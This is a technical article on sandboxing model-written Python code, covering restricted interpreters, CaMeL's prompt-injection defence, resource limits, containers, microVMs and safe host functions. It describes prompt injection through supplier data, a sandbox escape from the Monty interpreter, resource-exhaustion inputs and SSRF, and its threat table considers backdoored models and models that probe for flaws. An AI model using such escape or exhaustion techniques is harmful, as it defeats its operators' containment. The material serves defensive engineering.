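There is fairly good evidence that the subset of Python Monty supports is large enough for everyday agent scripts. Pydantic compared ordinary tool calls with scripts run in Monty in 5,276 graded runs, using five applications and eight models. On long tasks, scripts raised the success rate of claude-haiku-5-5 from 64% to 94%, and that of gpt-6-astra from 86% to 92%. One model solved every task both ways. Pydantic ran the benchmark itself and has not published the test code, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation. Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine for jobs that install packages, run build tools or use a real file system.

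The security evidence is more mixed. In February, Pydantic had the impression that a number of people had tried hard to break out and failed. Two months later, someone competing for a $5,000 prize escaped in less than two days. The lack of an escape in round 2 is encouraging, but one round can't outweigh that history. The interpreter is young, and every few weeks it gains features that add code an attacker can reach.

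Pydantic's claim is reasonable for code that handles the user's own data through a few harmless functions, because an attacker would first have to get instructions into the model's prompt and then find a new bug in Monty. The price list puts suppliers' text in the prompt, so an outer boundary is worth adding. Pydantic's move to separate processes and remote machines also supports adding one. Another option is Willison's "sandbox-in-a-sandbox", in which he compiled Monty to WebAssembly and ran it in a browser.

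### Starlark: a smaller language

Google created Starlark, originally called Skylark, for the configuration files of its build tool Bazel. It looks like Python, but Starlark programs cannot access files, the network or the clock unless the host adds functions that let them. Its designers consider it safe for untrusted code.

Starlark removes much more of Python than Monty does. The standard language has no classes, exception handling, `import` statement or `while` loop, and a function may not call itself. Every loop therefore runs over a finite collection, so a program cannot run forever, although a few nested loops over large ranges can still take years. Introspection is also much weaker than in Python. For instance, `type('12,50 EUR')` returns the text `"string"`, which a program cannot use to reach a class or list other classes.

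Starlark also protects shared data. After loading a file, it freezes the file's global values, and later attempts to change them fail. If `RATES` were one of those values, the mistaken `RATES.pop(currency)` would raise an error on the first Swedish price and leave the table intact. Freezing lets Bazel process many files at the same time without one affecting another.

`map_row` almost runs in Starlark unchanged. Starlark has `float`, `int` and the string method `replace`, but its standard built-ins don't include `round`, so the host would have to supply it. Models are also far better at Python than Starlark, and they tend to write `try`, f-strings or `import re`, which standard Starlark doesn't accept. The prompt should therefore include a working example.

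Starlark has separate implementations in Java, Go and Rust. The Java and Go versions rely on the garbage collector of the language they are written in, so they don't need the kind of code that failed in Monty. That is a good reason to use Starlark for a narrow job with simple rows. Monty suits agents better because their scripts often need exceptions, asynchronous calls and the ordinary Python that models tend to write.

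### CaMeL: tracking where values come from

Neither Monty nor Starlark can distinguish a legitimate host call from a harmful one. Suppose the shop's script emails a summary of price changes, and the generated code takes the recipient's address from a supplier's row. The host function receives a valid email address, and nothing in the call shows that an outsider chose it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a subset of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts particular values from it, but cannot call any tools. Hostile text can make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it never reaches the privileged model. Willison had proposed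 a similar division earlier.

That division alone would not protect the email address. CaMeL's interpreter also records each value's sources and who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result inherits the sources of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written in ordinary Python. An email policy could require that the recipient's address come from the user, or that the recipient already be allowed to read the attached document. If the check fails, the system can block the call or ask the user to approve it.

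Conditions make the tracking harder. In `if margin > 20: flag = 'high'`, the text `'high'` comes from the program, but anyone who sees it learns something about the margin. CaMeL has a strict mode that adds the condition's sources to values set inside the branch. This mode catches more leaks but blocks more harmless calls.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which an agent handles email, banking, travel and workplace messages. The benchmark plants hostile instructions in the data tools return, and measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds. In the revised paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The first version reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as ordinary tool calling. The tests used models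 from 2025, and stronger models may write better programs.

Seven percentage points is a small loss for a defence that doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover, however, because the privileged model must write its program without seeing the data. This is difficult when the model cannot predict the form of a tool's output, and it means the model cannot safely carry out a request such as "do what this email asks".

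The guarantee also doesn't cover every attack. Injected text can still make a summary misleading without changing any tool call. Code may also leak a secret indirectly, for example through the number of requests it makes. The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly, and the researchers released it as a research artifact with a warning that it probably contains bugs. The tracking controls what correctly running code may do with its data, so it complements a strong sandbox but does not replace one.

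Running CaMeL in full on the price list would be expensive if the quarantined model had to read each of the 100,000 rows. The shop can still apply CaMeL's central idea if the developer gives the model that writes `map_row` a description of the columns and a few invented sample rows instead of the suppliers' text. The suppliers then cannot influence the code of `map_row`, though the function may fail on formats missing from the invented rows.

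## Limits on time, memory and output

Even the strict whitelist for `map_row` lets code fill memory by multiplying a string. For example, `'x' * 1000000000000` would need about a terabyte. A whitelist can't prevent this, because the same operation is harmless with a small number, so the runner also has to limit time, memory and output.

### Exhaustion with permitted operations

An endless `while` loop is the simplest way for code to exhaust a machine's resources, but code can also do this without a loop. The expression `10 ** 10 ** 9` produces a number with a billion digits. Blocking the power operator doesn't help much, since squaring 10 by multiplication forty times in a row gives a number with more than a trillion digits.

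Regular expressions are easier to get wrong. Suppose the runner permits `re.sub` and the model writes the pattern `(\d+)+ EUR`, which has one repetition inside another. If a cell holds 30 digits and no currency, the matcher tries every way of dividing the digits into groups before it fails. There are over 500 million ways, and each further digit doubles the number.

A function's output can be much larger as text than it is in memory. For example, if a dictionary holds the same smaller dictionary under two keys, and this pattern repeats for 40 levels, the whole structure takes up a few kilobytes in memory but has more than a trillion entries when written out as text.

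Hostile data can make even a sound function run too long. The time needed to convert a string of digits to an integer can grow with the square of the string's length, so a supplier could stall `int(row['qty'])` by putting millions of digits in the `qty` cell. According to Pydantic's *Resource Limits*, Monty refuses to convert strings of more than 4,300 digits, which is also CPython's default limit.

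### Counting operations

An evaluator that carries out every operation itself can count them and stop at a maximum. The smolagents executor does this, and a wrapper for it published on Hugging Face gives the maximum as 10 million operations. If the whole price list is processed in one run, that allows an average of 100 operations per row. `map_row` has about 35 syntax nodes to evaluate, so it fits within the limit, but a function that examines every character of a long cell might exceed it.

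A limit on the operation count always stops the same code and data at the same point, however busy the machine is. But operations vary enormously in the time and memory they use. The terabyte string takes only a few operations, and the slow pattern match is a single function call. *Maximum Number of Operations*, from the manual for Rhai, a scripting language for Rust programs, describes Rhai's operation count as a very coarse measure of CPU use. Rhai doesn't limit the count unless the host sets a maximum.

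### Timers inside the host process

A runner built on `exec()` has no operation counter, so its author may use a timer instead. On Unix, `signal.alarm(5)` sends the process a signal after five seconds, and a handler can then raise an exception to stop `map_row`. According to Python's *signal* documentation, however, the signal only sets a flag when it arrives, and Python runs the handler later, for example before the next bytecode instruction. A long calculation in C, such as matching a regular expression against a large text, can delay the handler for any length of time.

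A timer thread is no better. In standard CPython, only one thread at a time can execute Python code, so a single native operation such as `sum(range(10**12))` normally keeps the timer thread from running until the operation ends. Even then, Python has no safe way for one thread to kill another. The smolagents executor runs in the host process, so its 30-second limit is not a reliable way to stop a native operation.

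The exception from a signal handler can also damage the host. It may be raised between any two instructions, including after code takes a lock but before it arranges to release the lock. If the runner permits exception handling, the generated code may catch the exception and keep running.

### Wall time and CPU time

Wall time is elapsed clock time, while CPU time counts only the time a processor spends running the code. On an idle machine, an endless loop uses one second of CPU time per second of wall time. If a legitimate job shares a processor core equally with three such loops, it gets a quarter of the core, so a job that needs one second of CPU time takes four seconds and would fail a three-second wall limit.

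CPU time is the fairer measure on a busy server, but it doesn't include time spent waiting. A function that sleeps for an hour uses almost no CPU time, yet it occupies a worker and delays the price list. A runner needs either a tight CPU limit for computation and a looser wall-clock limit for everything else, or a single wall-clock limit with enough slack for busy periods.

### Killing a separate process

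The host can run the generated code in a separate process and kill that process. On Unix, the host can send `SIGKILL`, which a process cannot catch, block or ignore, so this ends even a long native operation. The host keeps running but loses any results it has not yet received.

According to Chromium's copy of the Python documentation, `subprocess.run` kills the child process when its timeout expires and waits for it to end. `Popen.communicate` also accepts a timeout but leaves the child running. The caller then has to kill the child and finish reading from it, according to a reply to Oren (2024), who had asked on a Python mailing list about these extra steps in the official example. A host that omits the kill can report a timeout while an endless loop keeps running in the background.

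Killing the child may not be enough if the child has started another process. *subprocess.run timeout does not function if shell=True and capture_output=True* (Stinner, 2019) describes this problem on Windows. The grandchild keeps the output pipe open, so the host's second call to `communicate()` hangs until the grandchild exits or closes the pipe.

Large output can also use up the host's own memory. The usual methods collect everything the child prints before returning it, and the documentation for the asynchronous version (in a copy kept by LLVM) includes a warning against using it for large or unlimited data. A safer host reads the output in pieces and kills the child after a fixed number of bytes. A time limit does not limit how much memory the child requests in its first second.

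### Operating-system limits and control groups

On Linux, a process can set limits on itself before it runs the generated code. The runner from healeycodes uses `RLIMIT_CPU` to limit CPU time, `RLIMIT_AS` to limit address space, and `RLIMIT_FSIZE` to limit file size. With an address-space limit of 500 MB, a request for a terabyte of memory fails immediately.

Each limit has a soft and a hard value. When a process reaches the soft CPU limit, the kernel sends it a signal that it can catch, and repeats the signal every second. At the hard limit, the kernel sends `SIGKILL`, according to the manual page *getrlimit(2)*. If a runner sets only the soft value, the code can ignore it, so healeycodes sets both to the same number.

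healeycodes also uses `RLIMIT_FSIZE` to prevent an endless stream of printed text. This works when the output goes to a file. Debian's manual describes the limit as one on the files a process creates, and the pipe through which a host usually reads output is not such a file. The host still has to count the bytes it receives.

These memory and CPU limits apply to each process separately, so code that can start 20 processes with 500 MB each can use 10 GB. Control groups solve this by making all processes in a group share one memory allowance. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a mechanism for arranging processes in a hierarchy and distributing system resources among them. The Linux kernel's current edition includes `pids.max`, which caps the number of processes in a group.

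A control group can slow an endless loop without ending it. *Resource Limits*, a document for the small sandbox service Boxer, therefore lists processor share and a wall-clock limit as separate settings. If Boxer restricted an endless loop to half a core, the loop would still run until the wall-clock limit stopped it. A control group around the generated code doesn't cover the memory the host needs to read the results. healeycodes left control groups out to finish sooner, and suspected that the runner still lacked an important limit.

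### What Monty limits

Monty checks limits inside its interpreter and can also kill the worker process from outside. Several important limits are off by default:

| Setting | What it limits | If the host omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `max_memory` | Memory the session requests | No limit |
| `max_feed_duration_secs` | Execution time of one `feed_run` call | No limit |
| `max_turn_duration_secs` | Execution time between two exchanges with the host | No limit |
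| `max_total_sleep_secs` | Total time spent in ordinary sleeps | No limit |
| `max_recursion_depth` | Nested function calls | 1,000 |
| `max_suspensions` | Host calls and other pauses per session | 1,000 |
| `request_timeout` | Wall time until the worker's next reply | No limit locally, 10 seconds for remote workers |

With `max_memory` set, Monty rejects `'x' * 10**12` before allocating any memory for the result. When it can predict the size of an operation's result, it checks any estimate above 100 KB against the remaining allowance. For an integer power, it estimates the size by multiplying the number of bits in the base by the exponent, then applies a fourfold safety margin. Each kind of operation needs its own check, so the developers have to keep finding operations they missed. For example, CodSpeed's *Pre-check json.dumps indent string size against resource limits* shows benchmarks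 for a proposed change that adds a check for JSON indentation.

Pydantic's *Resource limits* describes a remaining gap in `re.findall`. When a pattern has more than one group, the results can accumulate between checks until they exceed a second, higher limit, which kills the worker. `max_memory` also doesn't count some memory, such as thread stacks, so Pydantic recommends setting an operating-system limit on the process as well.

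Time checks also have gaps. Monty reads the clock at every 256th bytecode instruction and, in some native loops, at every 64th item. Converting a string to lower case runs to the end without a check, although the memory limit bounds the string's length. The memory limit doesn't stop a long comparison of two deeply nested structures like the dictionary above, because the comparison needs almost no memory. If every container in the structures has fewer than 64 items, Monty never checks the clock during the comparison either, and Pydantic says that only `request_timeout` ends it.

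`request_timeout` restarts whenever the host answers a call. If it is set to 60 seconds and the generated code can call `rate('SEK')`, the code can compute for 59 seconds, make a quick call, and then compute for another 59. With the default limit of 1,000 suspensions, it could continue for about 16 hours. `max_turn_duration_secs` also restarts after each call, so it doesn't limit the total time either. `max_feed_duration_secs` limits computing time across the whole feed, because its clock pauses during a host call and then resumes from the same value. Pydantic recommends setting `request_timeout` and at least one duration limit for untrusted code. If the code can call the host, that duration limit should be `max_feed_duration_secs`.

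Time spent in a host function does not count towards either duration limit, so a slow function needs its own timeout. The suspension limit can also stop legitimate work. For example, a `map_row` that calls `rate()` for every row will fail after about 1,000 rows, so it is better to pass in the exchange rates as a dictionary.

Both duration limits measure wall time by default. On Linux, the host can choose CPU time for the whole pool, which prevents other jobs on the machine from using up a session's allowance. If the host chooses CPU time, Monty also requires a `request_timeout`.

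After a memory or time limit fires, the host should discard the session, because Monty may have stopped mid-operation and left the session's memory in an inconsistent state. The generated code cannot catch these errors, and the pool does not close the session. Another `feed_run` would start with a fresh time allowance and might appear to succeed while working with damaged data. For the price list, that could mean wrong prices with no error message. The worker process remains usable. A recursion error does not damage the session.

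### Limits for the price list

Good limits start from a trial run on realistic data. Suppose the trial shows that `map_row` takes 10 microseconds per row, and that a row needs 1 KB of memory before conversion and 1 KB afterwards. An output row like the one in the example is about 50 bytes as text. With batches of 1,000 rows, the shop could choose these limits:

| | One row | Batch of 1,000 | All 100,000 rows |
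|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 10 microseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1 second |
| Time limit | None | 1 second | 30 seconds |
| Expected memory in the worker | 4 KB | 4 MB | 4 MB, one batch at a time |
| Memory limit | None | 32 MB | 32 MB |
| Expected output | 50 bytes | 50 KB | 5 MB |
| Output limit | 500 bytes | 500 KB | 50 MB |

Expected memory is 4 KB per row rather than 2 KB because Monty needs room for about three copies of a value it returns to the host. Sending the whole list at once would take around 400 MB. The 32 MB limit leaves room for unusually long cells. If a list outside the function kept every row, at 1 KB each, it would reach the limit about a third of the way through.

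A batch may take 100 times as long as expected, which allows for a busy machine. But 100 batches that each stayed just under one second would take 100 seconds, and Monty has no limit for a session's whole lifetime. The host has to enforce the 30 seconds itself:

```python
import time
from pydantic_monty import CollectString, Monty

LIMITS = {
    'max_feed_duration_secs': 1.0,
    'max_memory': 32_000_000,
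    'max_suspensions': 10,
}

def convert(source, rows):
    results = []
    printed = CollectString(max_bytes=10_000)
    deadline = time.monotonic() + 30
    with Monty(request_timeout=5) as pool:
        with pool.checkout(limits=LIMITS, os_policy={'sleep': 'zero'}) as session:
            session.feed_run(source, print_callback=printed)
            for start in range(0, len(rows), 1000):
                if time.monotonic() > deadline:
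                    raise TimeoutError('the job took more than 30 seconds')
                results += session.feed_run(
                    '[map_row(row) for row in rows]',
                    inputs={'rows': rows[start:start + 1000]},
                    print_callback=printed,
                )
    return results
```

Any error exits both `with` blocks, so the host never reuses a damaged session. The deadline check runs between batches, so the job can overrun by one batch. `map_row` doesn't need to sleep or call the host, so the code makes sleeps return immediately and allows only ten suspensions.

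Pydantic's *Pools* explains that printed text goes to the host's output unless the host supplies a collector. The collector's default limit is 10 MiB, which is generous for a function that shouldn't print anything, so the example lowers it to 10,000 bytes. The host also has to enforce the output limits in the table by measuring each row before storing the result. Before that check, `max_memory` limits a single returned value to roughly a third of its setting.

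The time limit applies to a batch, so if one bad row uses the entire second, the host loses the other 999 results. The host can find that row by rerunning the batch in a new session, one row at a time. This takes up to 1,000 calls to `feed_run`, but only for a batch that has already failed.

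## Processes, containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

If code escapes an interpreter, an outer boundary can still contain it. These boundaries differ mainly in how much they share with the host. Code has to make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, connect to a server or start a program. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the host's kernel can usually take over the host.

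| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a break requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subprocess | Kernel, user account, files, network | Nothing, because the code already has the host's rights |
| Filtered process or bubblewrap | Kernel, and whatever files and network the rules permit | A kernel bug or a gap in the rules |
| Container | Kernel | A bug in the kernel or in the program that sets up the container |
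| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's services | A bug in gVisor, then another in the restrictions around it |
| MicroVM | Hardware, and the program that runs the virtual machine | A bug in that program or in the hardware's virtualization |
| WebAssembly | Usually the host's process | A bug in the WebAssembly runtime, or a host function that does too much |
| V8 isolate | The host's process | A bug in the V8 JavaScript engine, or a host function that does too much |

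### Filtered processes and bubblewrap

A plain subprocess lets the host kill runaway code, but it doesn't protect the host's files. The runner from healeycodes adds seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls. The new process starts with normal rights, installs a filter that it cannot remove, and then runs the generated code. If that code reaches `open` through Python's classes, the kernel still refuses the call. But seccomp can't distinguish between files, so a filter that permits opening files lets the code open any file the account can read.

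Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts access by directory. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines it with seccomp in a tool that needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. All ten checks of the tool gave the intended result. For example, it blocked reads outside the permitted directories and connections to hosts not on the allowed list. The checks tested ordinary operations, not attacks, and Wang and Zheng leave kernel bugs out of scope. They recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers.

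Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system. In *sandbubble*, Stowers (2026) uses it to run model-written Python. The code can access read-only system directories, a Python environment and one writable folder, but not the user's home directory or SSH keys. Stowers considers this suitable for internal code but not for hostile public input, because the code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel.

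### Containers

A container has its own file system, process list and network settings but shares the host's kernel. Docker's default filter blocks a few dozen system calls and permits about 360, so an attacker can still try to exploit a lot of kernel code.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux server and counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over 24 months, against 11 in the isolation software of all five products. The kernel count overstates the danger because many of the bugs are in parts that a container can't reach, but every bug that an ordinary program can trigger also threatens a container's host. Containers also reveal more about the host. Daytona, the container product, exposed host details in 10 of 28 tests, including disk serial numbers, while E2B, which uses microVMs, exposed none.

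On one day in November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, disclosed three vulnerabilities that let code escape a container and released fixes for them. All three involved mistakes in how runc mounts special system files for a new container. An attacker who changed a path at the right moment could redirect runc's work to the host. Runc had already had at least three vulnerabilities of this kind. These flaws arise while runc is setting up the container, so generated code has less opportunity to exploit them if the operator always starts its own fixed image.

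### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the code and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go that answers the code's system calls itself. When a program asks for its process number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and makes no call to the host, as gVisor explains in an introduction to its security. Other requests still lead to calls on the host. If one sandboxed process waits for data from another, the Sentry may ask the host's kernel to pause it, but the code never chooses the arguments of that call.

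The Sentry itself runs under a strict filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the Sentry could make 84 different system calls. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it is not normally allowed to open host files or create host sockets. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore still has to get past Linux's own restrictions to reach the host.

gVisor's extra layer slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a deployment for healthcare agents in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20 to 40 percent to the time taken by sequential file reads. `map_row` doesn't open network connections or read files, so gVisor would slow it very little. Some programs fail under gVisor because the Sentry doesn't implement every system call.

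### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates it from the host. Code that takes over this guest kernel must still attack the virtual machine monitor to get out. The monitor is the host program that supplies the guest with its disk and network devices, and a microVM keeps it small. Firecracker, the monitor AWS developed, has a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. A second program, the jailer, confines Firecracker before the guest starts. According to *SideKernel* (2026), AWS runs its Lambda and Fargate services this way, and the hosted sandboxes of E2B and Vercel also use microVMs.

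MicroVMs have also had flaws that could help an attacker escape to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reported two in Firecracker in 2026. One lets a guest write out of bounds in the monitor's memory, and the other lets an attacker overwrite host files through a symbolic link in the jailer. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete takeover of the host with either. In May 2026 a similar monitor, Cloud Hypervisor, had a use-after-free bug in its virtual disk that, according to the advisory, an attacker could turn into a full escape.

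Security fixes only help once they are installed, and when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked, the self-hosted version of E2B had not changed its default Firecracker version for 399 days. They found no published vulnerability in libkrun, the monitor used by microsandbox, but they also found no public program of automated testing, so they reasonably treat its safety as unmeasured.

MicroVMs and gVisor are both clearly safer than an ordinary container, but experts disagree on whether a microVM is safer than gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor lower because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's maintainers argue that virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system secure, since the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a system call. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no gVisor escape in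 the 24 months they studied, but all of these products had too few flaws for the counts to show which is safer.

### WebAssembly, Pyodide and V8 isolates

A WebAssembly program works in a block of memory that its runtime assigns and cannot address anything outside it. It also can't make system calls and must instead use functions that the host supplies. WASI is a standard set of these functions for files, clocks and similar services.

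CPython can be compiled to WebAssembly. Code can still get from a string to `open`, but `open` can reach only the directories the host provides. A memory-safety bug in CPython's C code can corrupt only the block of memory assigned to the WebAssembly module. WebAssembly therefore suits `map_row`, which needs ordinary Python and no packages. Packages with parts written in C, such as `pandas`, need a special build, and network connections and threads don't work in the build that Pydantic tested. Pydantic ran it with the Wasmtime runtime inside the application's process. A separate process with few privileges is safer, because an escape from the sandbox would then not reach the host directly.

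Pyodide, the WebAssembly build of CPython behind mcp-run-python, supports many more packages, but its bridge to JavaScript lets generated code do whatever the surrounding JavaScript is allowed to do. On a server, the isolation therefore usually comes from Deno, a JavaScript runtime that can deny access to files and the network. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* rates Pyodide's security as "poor". Pydantic sells a competitor, but the flaws in its own mcp-run-python support the criticism.

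V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, can run several isolates in one process, each with its own objects and memory. This is a stronger separation than vm2's proxies, because an isolate doesn't hold references to the host's objects. But the isolates share a process, so a memory-safety bug in V8 could expose them all. Rivet's *Security Model* describes agentOS, which runs JavaScript in an isolate and handles system calls with its own kernel. Rivet claims that there are no host escapes, but the product is in beta and still under security review. Python code would have to run in Pyodide inside the isolate.

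### How long each boundary takes to start

Pydantic's product page for its interpreter, *Monty*, compares the time needed to get a new sandbox and calculate 1 + 1. It lists 0.8 milliseconds for Monty, 16 for WASI, 195 for local Docker, 1,500 for a hosted service and 2,700 for Pyodide in Deno.

The comparison comes from Monty's vendor, Pydantic, and favours Monty because Monty's figure is for a worker process that is already running, while the others start from nothing. Creating a new Monty pool takes about 5 milliseconds, which is fairer to compare with WASI's 16. The WASI figure assumes that Wasmtime has already compiled CPython; otherwise, WASI takes about 340 milliseconds. The hosted figure comes from one service, Daytona, which advertises less than 90 milliseconds for creating a sandbox. Pydantic could not reproduce that, even from data centres close to the service.

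Independent tests give a similar order. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) reports that an empty function takes 5.6 milliseconds to start in Wasmtime and 94.1 in Firecracker, or 30.1 if the virtual machine's network and other parts are ready beforehand. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the designers' paper, gives a boot time of about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request that starts the virtual machine. Wang and Zheng measured about 6 milliseconds for a trivial command in Sandlock and 44 times as long, roughly a quarter of a second, in Docker. Their Docker result is close to Pydantic's, which was measured on a different machine.

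Loading packages can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that `pandas`, PyTorch and NLTK each took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds to import from disk in a fresh container. Compiling the Python files ahead of time cut this to 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a container's memory with the package already loaded, took at most 0.42 seconds. The container needed 17.4 seconds when the machine first had to download the image. For a job that uses `pandas`, preparing the image therefore matters more than choosing between Docker and Firecracker.

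### What start-up costs for 100,000 rows

With Pydantic's figures, and one sandbox starting after another, the price list would spend this much time on start-up alone:

| Boundary | New sandbox per row | One per 1,000 rows | One for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty, from a pool | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds | Under 1 millisecond |
| WASI, precompiled | 27 minutes | 1.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
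| Plain Python subprocess | 50 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Docker | 5.4 hours | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Hosted service | 42 hours | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| Pyodide in Deno | 75 hours | 4.5 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

`map_row` itself takes about one second for the whole list, so starting a new Docker container for each row would multiply the running time by nearly 20,000. Starting ten containers at once would shorten the wait to about half an hour but use at least as much processor time. If the shop sends the list as one batch, Docker's start-up time hardly matters.

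The 80-second estimate for Monty is probably too high for this job, because Pydantic measured the 0.8-millisecond checkout after the worker had been idle for a second. Without the pause, a checkout took 0.04 milliseconds, or about 4 seconds for 100,000 rows. But these checkouts reuse worker processes, so they don't give each row the protection of a new process.

### Sharing a sandbox between rows

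Rows that share a sandbox can affect one another. A function can store one row's price in a list and copy it into the output for a later row, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. If the rows belong to different shops, one shop may receive another's prices. The outer boundary doesn't stop this, because both rows are inside it.

The host should therefore group rows by customer and start a new sandbox for each group. With 200 shops, that means 200 Docker containers and 39 seconds of start-up, compared with 5.4 hours if each row had its own container. AWS Lambda similarly reuses a microVM for many successive calls, but only for calls to the same function.

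The shop's own rows come from several suppliers, but they can share a sandbox because the shop owns the whole result. A new sandbox per row would add little protection. It would stop hostile code from carrying data between rows, but the code could still recognize a rival supplier's products by their product codes and raise their prices one row at a time.

A snapshot can also carry one customer's data to another, so the host should take it after loading the interpreter and any packages but before the first customer's rows arrive. Readie follows this pattern by cloning a container from the snapshot for each request and destroying the container afterwards. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that sharing live memory between requests can weaken isolation.

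### Settings that undo the isolation

A single setting can give the code access that no escape would be needed to get:

| Setting | What it gives the code | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Docker socket mounted in the sandbox | Control of the Docker service, which can start a new container with full access to the host | Never mount it |
| Shared host directory | Everything in the directory, including any passwords | Send rows through the input stream, or share one read-only folder |
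| Root user or privileged mode | More ways to attack the kernel, and in privileged mode no standard filters | An ordinary user without extra rights |
| Open network | A way to send data out and to call internal services | No network |
| Inherited environment variables | The host's passwords and API keys | An empty environment |
| Reachable cloud metadata address | Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud account | Block the address and give the machine no account rights |

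Stronger isolation software doesn't make these settings safe. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an escape through a mounted Docker socket is not a gVisor vulnerability, because secure deployments don't expose the socket. The same applies to deliberately shared host directories and to kernel attacks made possible by giving the sandbox the host's network.

Products can also have unsafe defaults. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's self-hosted version starts every container in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's system-call filter. Operators can change this only by editing Daytona's source code. sandbubble leaves the network on unless the user disables it. In *Setting Up a Secure Python Sandbox for LLM Agents*, Shemyakov uses gVisor, a non-root user and resource limits, but lists network filtering as work still to do before production.

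Network access needs particular care because code may be able to do harm without escaping the sandbox. gVisor's maintainers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". If an internal service accepts requests from the sandbox without a password, the code needs only a permitted connection to use it. Most cloud providers also offer each virtual machine an internal address that returns its settings and often temporary credentials.

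For the price list, a container with safe settings takes one command:

```
docker run --rm -i --network none --read-only \
  --user 65534:65534 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 256m --pids-limit 32 price-runner
```

`price-runner` is an image with Python and a small program that reads rows from its input. The command runs it without network access, a shared directory or administrator rights. By default, Docker doesn't copy the host's environment variables into a container. On a machine with gVisor installed, adding `--runtime=runsc` runs the same image under the Sentry.

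### Choosing a boundary

The choice depends on who can influence the code and whose data a sandbox escape would expose. The price list needs at least the container described above, with a restricted interpreter inside it. A service that converts lists for many shops should use gVisor or a microVM. The table assumes safe settings and limits on time, memory and output.

| Source of harm | Weakest adequate boundary | Reason |
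|---|---|---|
| The model's honest mistakes | A restricted interpreter in a separate process | Mistakes rarely follow an escape route, and the host can kill the process if the code hangs |
| Prompt injection, with one customer's data on the machine | A container with a restricted interpreter inside | The attacker has to steer the model, escape the interpreter and then break the container |
| Prompt injection, with several customers' data on the machine | gVisor or a microVM, new for each customer | One bug in a shared kernel could expose every customer |
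| A backdoored model | A container for one customer's data, gVisor or a microVM for several | The model can write code as hostile as any that an injection produces |
| A tampered package | A container for one customer's data, gVisor or a microVM for several | The package runs outside the interpreter's checks and may contain native code |
| A model that tries to gain access | A microVM on a separate machine that holds no credentials | The model may search for unknown flaws, so a successful break should reach as little as possible |

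## Passing data and functions in and results out

Even a perfect sandbox lets generated code use whatever the host hands to it. `map_row` needs only a row of strings. But if it also has to look up exchange rates for Swedish prices, the quickest solution is a host function that fetches any web address:

```python
from urllib.request import urlopen

def fetch(url):
    return urlopen(url).read().decode()
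```

`fetch` runs on the host, so it can reach every internal service that the host can. `urlopen` also accepts addresses that begin with `file:`, so the code can use `fetch` to read the host's files. Even a script in Monty would regain file and network access this way. Pydantic calls such a function "an unconstrained filesystem or network primitive that you wrote" and advises developers to validate its arguments like any other untrusted input.

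### A host function that takes a currency, not an address

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a service that fetches images. An attacker gives it an address on the company's intranet, and the service returns a document the attacker could not have opened directly. Even if the service returns nothing, its response time can reveal whether something exists at that address.

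The repaired function takes a currency code and builds the address itself:

```python
import requests

CURRENCIES = {'SEK', 'DKK', 'PLN'}

def rate(currency):
    if type(currency) is not str or currency not in CURRENCIES:
        raise ValueError('currency not permitted')
    reply = requests.get(
        'https://rates.example/latest',
        params={'from': currency, 'to': 'EUR'},
        allow_redirects=False, timeout=5,
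    )
    if reply.status_code != 200:
        raise RuntimeError('no rate available')
    return float(reply.json()['rate'])
```

According to Adobe's *Server-side request forgery (SSRF)*, the most effective measure is to refuse addresses from users. The function also follows advice in OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), a guide to common security flaws in web applications, by disabling redirects and returning a single number instead of the raw reply. A function that reads files can likewise take a supplier's name and look up the path in a dictionary on the host.

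Some jobs do need addresses from outside, for example to download suppliers' product photos. For these, OWASP recommends a whitelist of schemes, ports and destinations, and warns against blacklists and regular expressions. The host also has to check every request, including redirects. OSV's *GHSA-fv5p-p927-qmxr* (2026) describes a function in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, that checked only the first address and then followed redirects, so a public page could forward the request to an internal service.

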